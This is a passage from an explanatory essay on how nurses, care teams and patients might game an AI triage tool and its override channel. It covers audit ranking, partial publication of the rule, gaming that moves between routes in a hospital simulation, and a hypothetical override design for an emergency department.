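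How busy the department was during an override can help show whether the nurse was using clinical knowledge or exaggerating to get the patient seen sooner. When the waiting room is nearly empty, raising a patient's priority hardly shortens the wait, so a nurse gains little by exaggerating. Override reasons that predict illness on quiet shifts are more trustworthy than those that appear mainly when the department is full. The comparison is imperfect because tired nurses on busy shifts also make more honest mistakes.

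Developers might also give less weight to overrides from places where gaming is likely. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proves that, without strong assumptions, data can't show exactly how readily a particular participant games a model. But its method can rank participants by estimating the differences in reported data that their behaviour causes. In tests, it found the worst offenders with fewer audits than other methods. In a case study with real data, the ranking correlated with suspected drivers of gaming. Such a ranking is a good way to choose whom to audit, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, because a department could rank high if its patients differ in ways the data don't show.

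### How much of the rule to publish

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the risk of gaming justifies secrecy far less often than its defenders suppose. Secrecy seems like an easy defence because people can't aim for a threshold they don't know. But Cofone and Strandburg define gaming as socially undesirable behaviour that brings someone an unwarranted favourable decision, which excludes using the rule to avoid an unjustified refusal. On that view, patients are using the information well if they learn that breathlessness matters and remember to mention it.

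In earlier work, the same two legal scholars argued that disclosure is likely to help people game a system only in limited circumstances. The model of gaming pressure suggests that, in triage, the information would have to reveal an input that people can change or misreport, the change would have to be less trouble to them than the priority is worth, and nobody would have to be likely to notice in time. Publishing the exact pain rating that moves a patient to level 2 could meet all three conditions, but publishing the weight given to a patient's age would not meet the first.

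Cofone and Strandburg's main concern is that an organisation may cite the risk of gaming to hide a bad design. They treat the organisation as an agent of the public that also has its own interests. Their remedy starts with publishing error rates, which doesn't help anyone game the system. If a triage tool missed 5% of emergencies among patients who speak English well and 15% among the rest, they would presume that the organisation should disclose more unless it could justify the gap.

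They also argue that publication need not be all or nothing, because different audiences need different information. For a triage tool, this might mean the following.

| Information | Who should have it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs that need urgent care | Everyone | Patients can't report a symptom that they don't know matters |
| Types of input, training data and error rates | Everyone | The public can see whom the tool serves badly |
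| Exact weights and thresholds | Regulators and independent auditors | They can test the tool without showing people where to aim |
| Which overrides reviewers will examine | Nobody in advance | Staff can't save their honesty for the cases under review |

Withholding exact thresholds also has drawbacks. Experienced users can learn them by trial and error, which gives them an advantage over first-time patients. Clinicians may also distrust a tool they can't understand. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that people who don't understand or trust a system may game it even when honesty would serve them better. But they also point out that hospitals adopted matching programs for kidney exchanges because the programs worked well, even though clinicians don't understand their details. A hospital may therefore be able to keep some details private if it publishes good evidence of the results.

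### When gaming moves to another route

A measure that stops one kind of gaming may lead people to try another. Wang, Xu and colleagues studied this in *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) using Medi-Sim, a simulated hospital where administrators set financial incentives, bonuses, capacity and audits. Care teams then decide how to code a patient's illness for billing, whom to accept, whom to delay, how much effort to put into treatment, and how to triage. Each team weighs income, patients' health, bonuses and its own workload.

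When teams cared equally about money and quality, more frequent audits cut the rate of up-coding, the exaggeration of diagnoses for higher payment, from 63.6% to 0.1%. But the teams' preference for simple cases more than doubled, which a regulator who looked only at billing would have missed. Teams avoided difficult cases because they could no longer make them profitable by up-coding.

Other measures had similar side effects. With the same balance of money and quality, teams delayed 29% of complex patients but only 1% of simple ones. Larger bonuses also made the performance measure a worse guide to patients' true health. The correlation between the two was −0.447 with no bonus and −0.839 with the largest, so teams with higher scores tended to do less for their patients' health.

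Wang and colleagues then had a language model repeatedly rewrite the rules to improve them. Compared with a set of rules designed for profit, the best program eliminated up-coding, cut rejections from 6.8% to 3.3% and kept about 75% of the hospital's funds. However, the language model could also edit part of the formula by which simulated staff choose a billing code, and Wang and colleagues attribute the end of up-coding to a very large penalty in that formula. A real hospital can't change its staff's motives this way, although software that blocked implausible codes might have a similar effect.

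The simulation also uses invented patients and isn't calibrated to any real hospital. Its teams follow fixed behavioural formulas that tie all their choices to the same interests, so some movement between routes is built in. Its results therefore can't be used to estimate how much gaming would move between routes in practice. The direction of the shift is plausible, though, and OPTN's heart committee expected a similar one from balloon pumps to exception requests.

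A reform therefore has to be judged by its combined effect on all the routes to undeserved priority. Suppose that 60 patients a year move up through weak exception requests and 20 through devices they don't need. Stricter review cuts the weak requests to 20 but raises the number of unneeded devices to 45. Undeserved promotions fall by only 15, from 80 to 65, although the board's records would show a fall of 40. The reform may still have done more harm than good, because 25 more patients have had an unnecessary procedure.

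### An override channel for an emergency department

The following design is hypothetical. A hospital uses an AI tool that recommends one of five triage levels, and nurses may assign a different one. Its override channel works like this:

1. A nurse can raise a patient to level 1 or 2 with a single entry, and the patient moves up at once.
2. Within 15 minutes, the nurse records a reason, and a colleague repeats the vital signs.
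3. If the patient is still waiting after 30 minutes, a senior nurse who oversees the whole queue examines the patient and confirms or changes the level.
4. If a nurse wants to lower a recommended level 1 or 2, a second nurse must agree first.
5. The system keeps the first version of every input, along with the recommendation it produced.
6. Each week, experienced nurses review a random 5% of overrides and a sample of cases in which someone changed an input after seeing the recommendation. They don't see the outcomes.

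Suppose a 58-year-old man says he has indigestion, and the tool recommends level 3. The nurse sees that he is grey and sweating and raises him to level 2. A doctor examines him within minutes, before anyone asks the nurse to justify her decision. The nurse then records what she saw. If the man turns out to have ordinary indigestion, reviewers can still conclude from her record that she was right to worry.

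Later that evening, the same nurse sees an angry man with mild back pain who could safely wait. She could raise his level to calm him down, but she would have to give a reason, and the senior nurse would probably move him back. She could also change his pain rating from 4 to 9 and let the tool recommend a higher level. This would be easier if the hospital reviewed only overrides, so the design also keeps the first rating and samples later changes for review.

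Each feature could also get in the way of an honest decision.

| Feature | What it helps to prevent | Honest decision it might block |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | Upgrades that nobody can explain | An upgrade based on a hunch that the nurse can't put into words |
| Check after 30 minutes | Weak upgrades that last all evening | Priority for a patient whose dangerous symptoms come and go |
| Second nurse for downgrades | Clearing a crowded urgent queue by lowering levels | A correct downgrade when no second nurse is free |
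| Record of first entries | Changing a pain rating to get a different recommendation | A correction that a nurse avoids because it might look suspicious |
| Random review | Habitual exaggeration | A sound upgrade by a nurse who fears criticism |

The hospital can reduce some of these problems by accepting "I am worried about this patient" as a reason for an upgrade. It can also promise to penalize nurses only for false entries, not for upgrades that turn out to be unnecessary. The design doesn't cap upgrades, because the sickest patient might arrive after the limit had been reached.

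Letting nurses' upgrades take effect at once makes sense even if most are unnecessary. In the earlier example, where missing an emergency is nine times as bad as an unnecessary upgrade, upgrades need to be right only 10% of the time. If nurses make 20 upgrades a day and four are right, they are right 20% of the time.

The weekly review would show whether the department was close to the 10% limit. At 20 upgrades a day, a 5% sample is about seven a week, or 365 a year. If the reviewers judged 73 of those justified, the true share would probably be between 16% and 24%, well above the limit. A year is a long time to wait for that estimate, so a new channel would need a larger sample in its first months.

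The hospital would also have to watch for behaviour that the channel doesn't cover. Patients may describe their symptoms differently once they learn what leads to a higher triage level, and nurses may stop lowering levels because finding a colleague takes too long. If overrides fell by half after the reviews began but late changes to pain ratings doubled, the gaming might simply have moved from overrides to inputs. To find out, a hospital group could introduce the reviews in some departments before others and compare overrides, changed inputs, waiting times and the number of patients who got worse while waiting.
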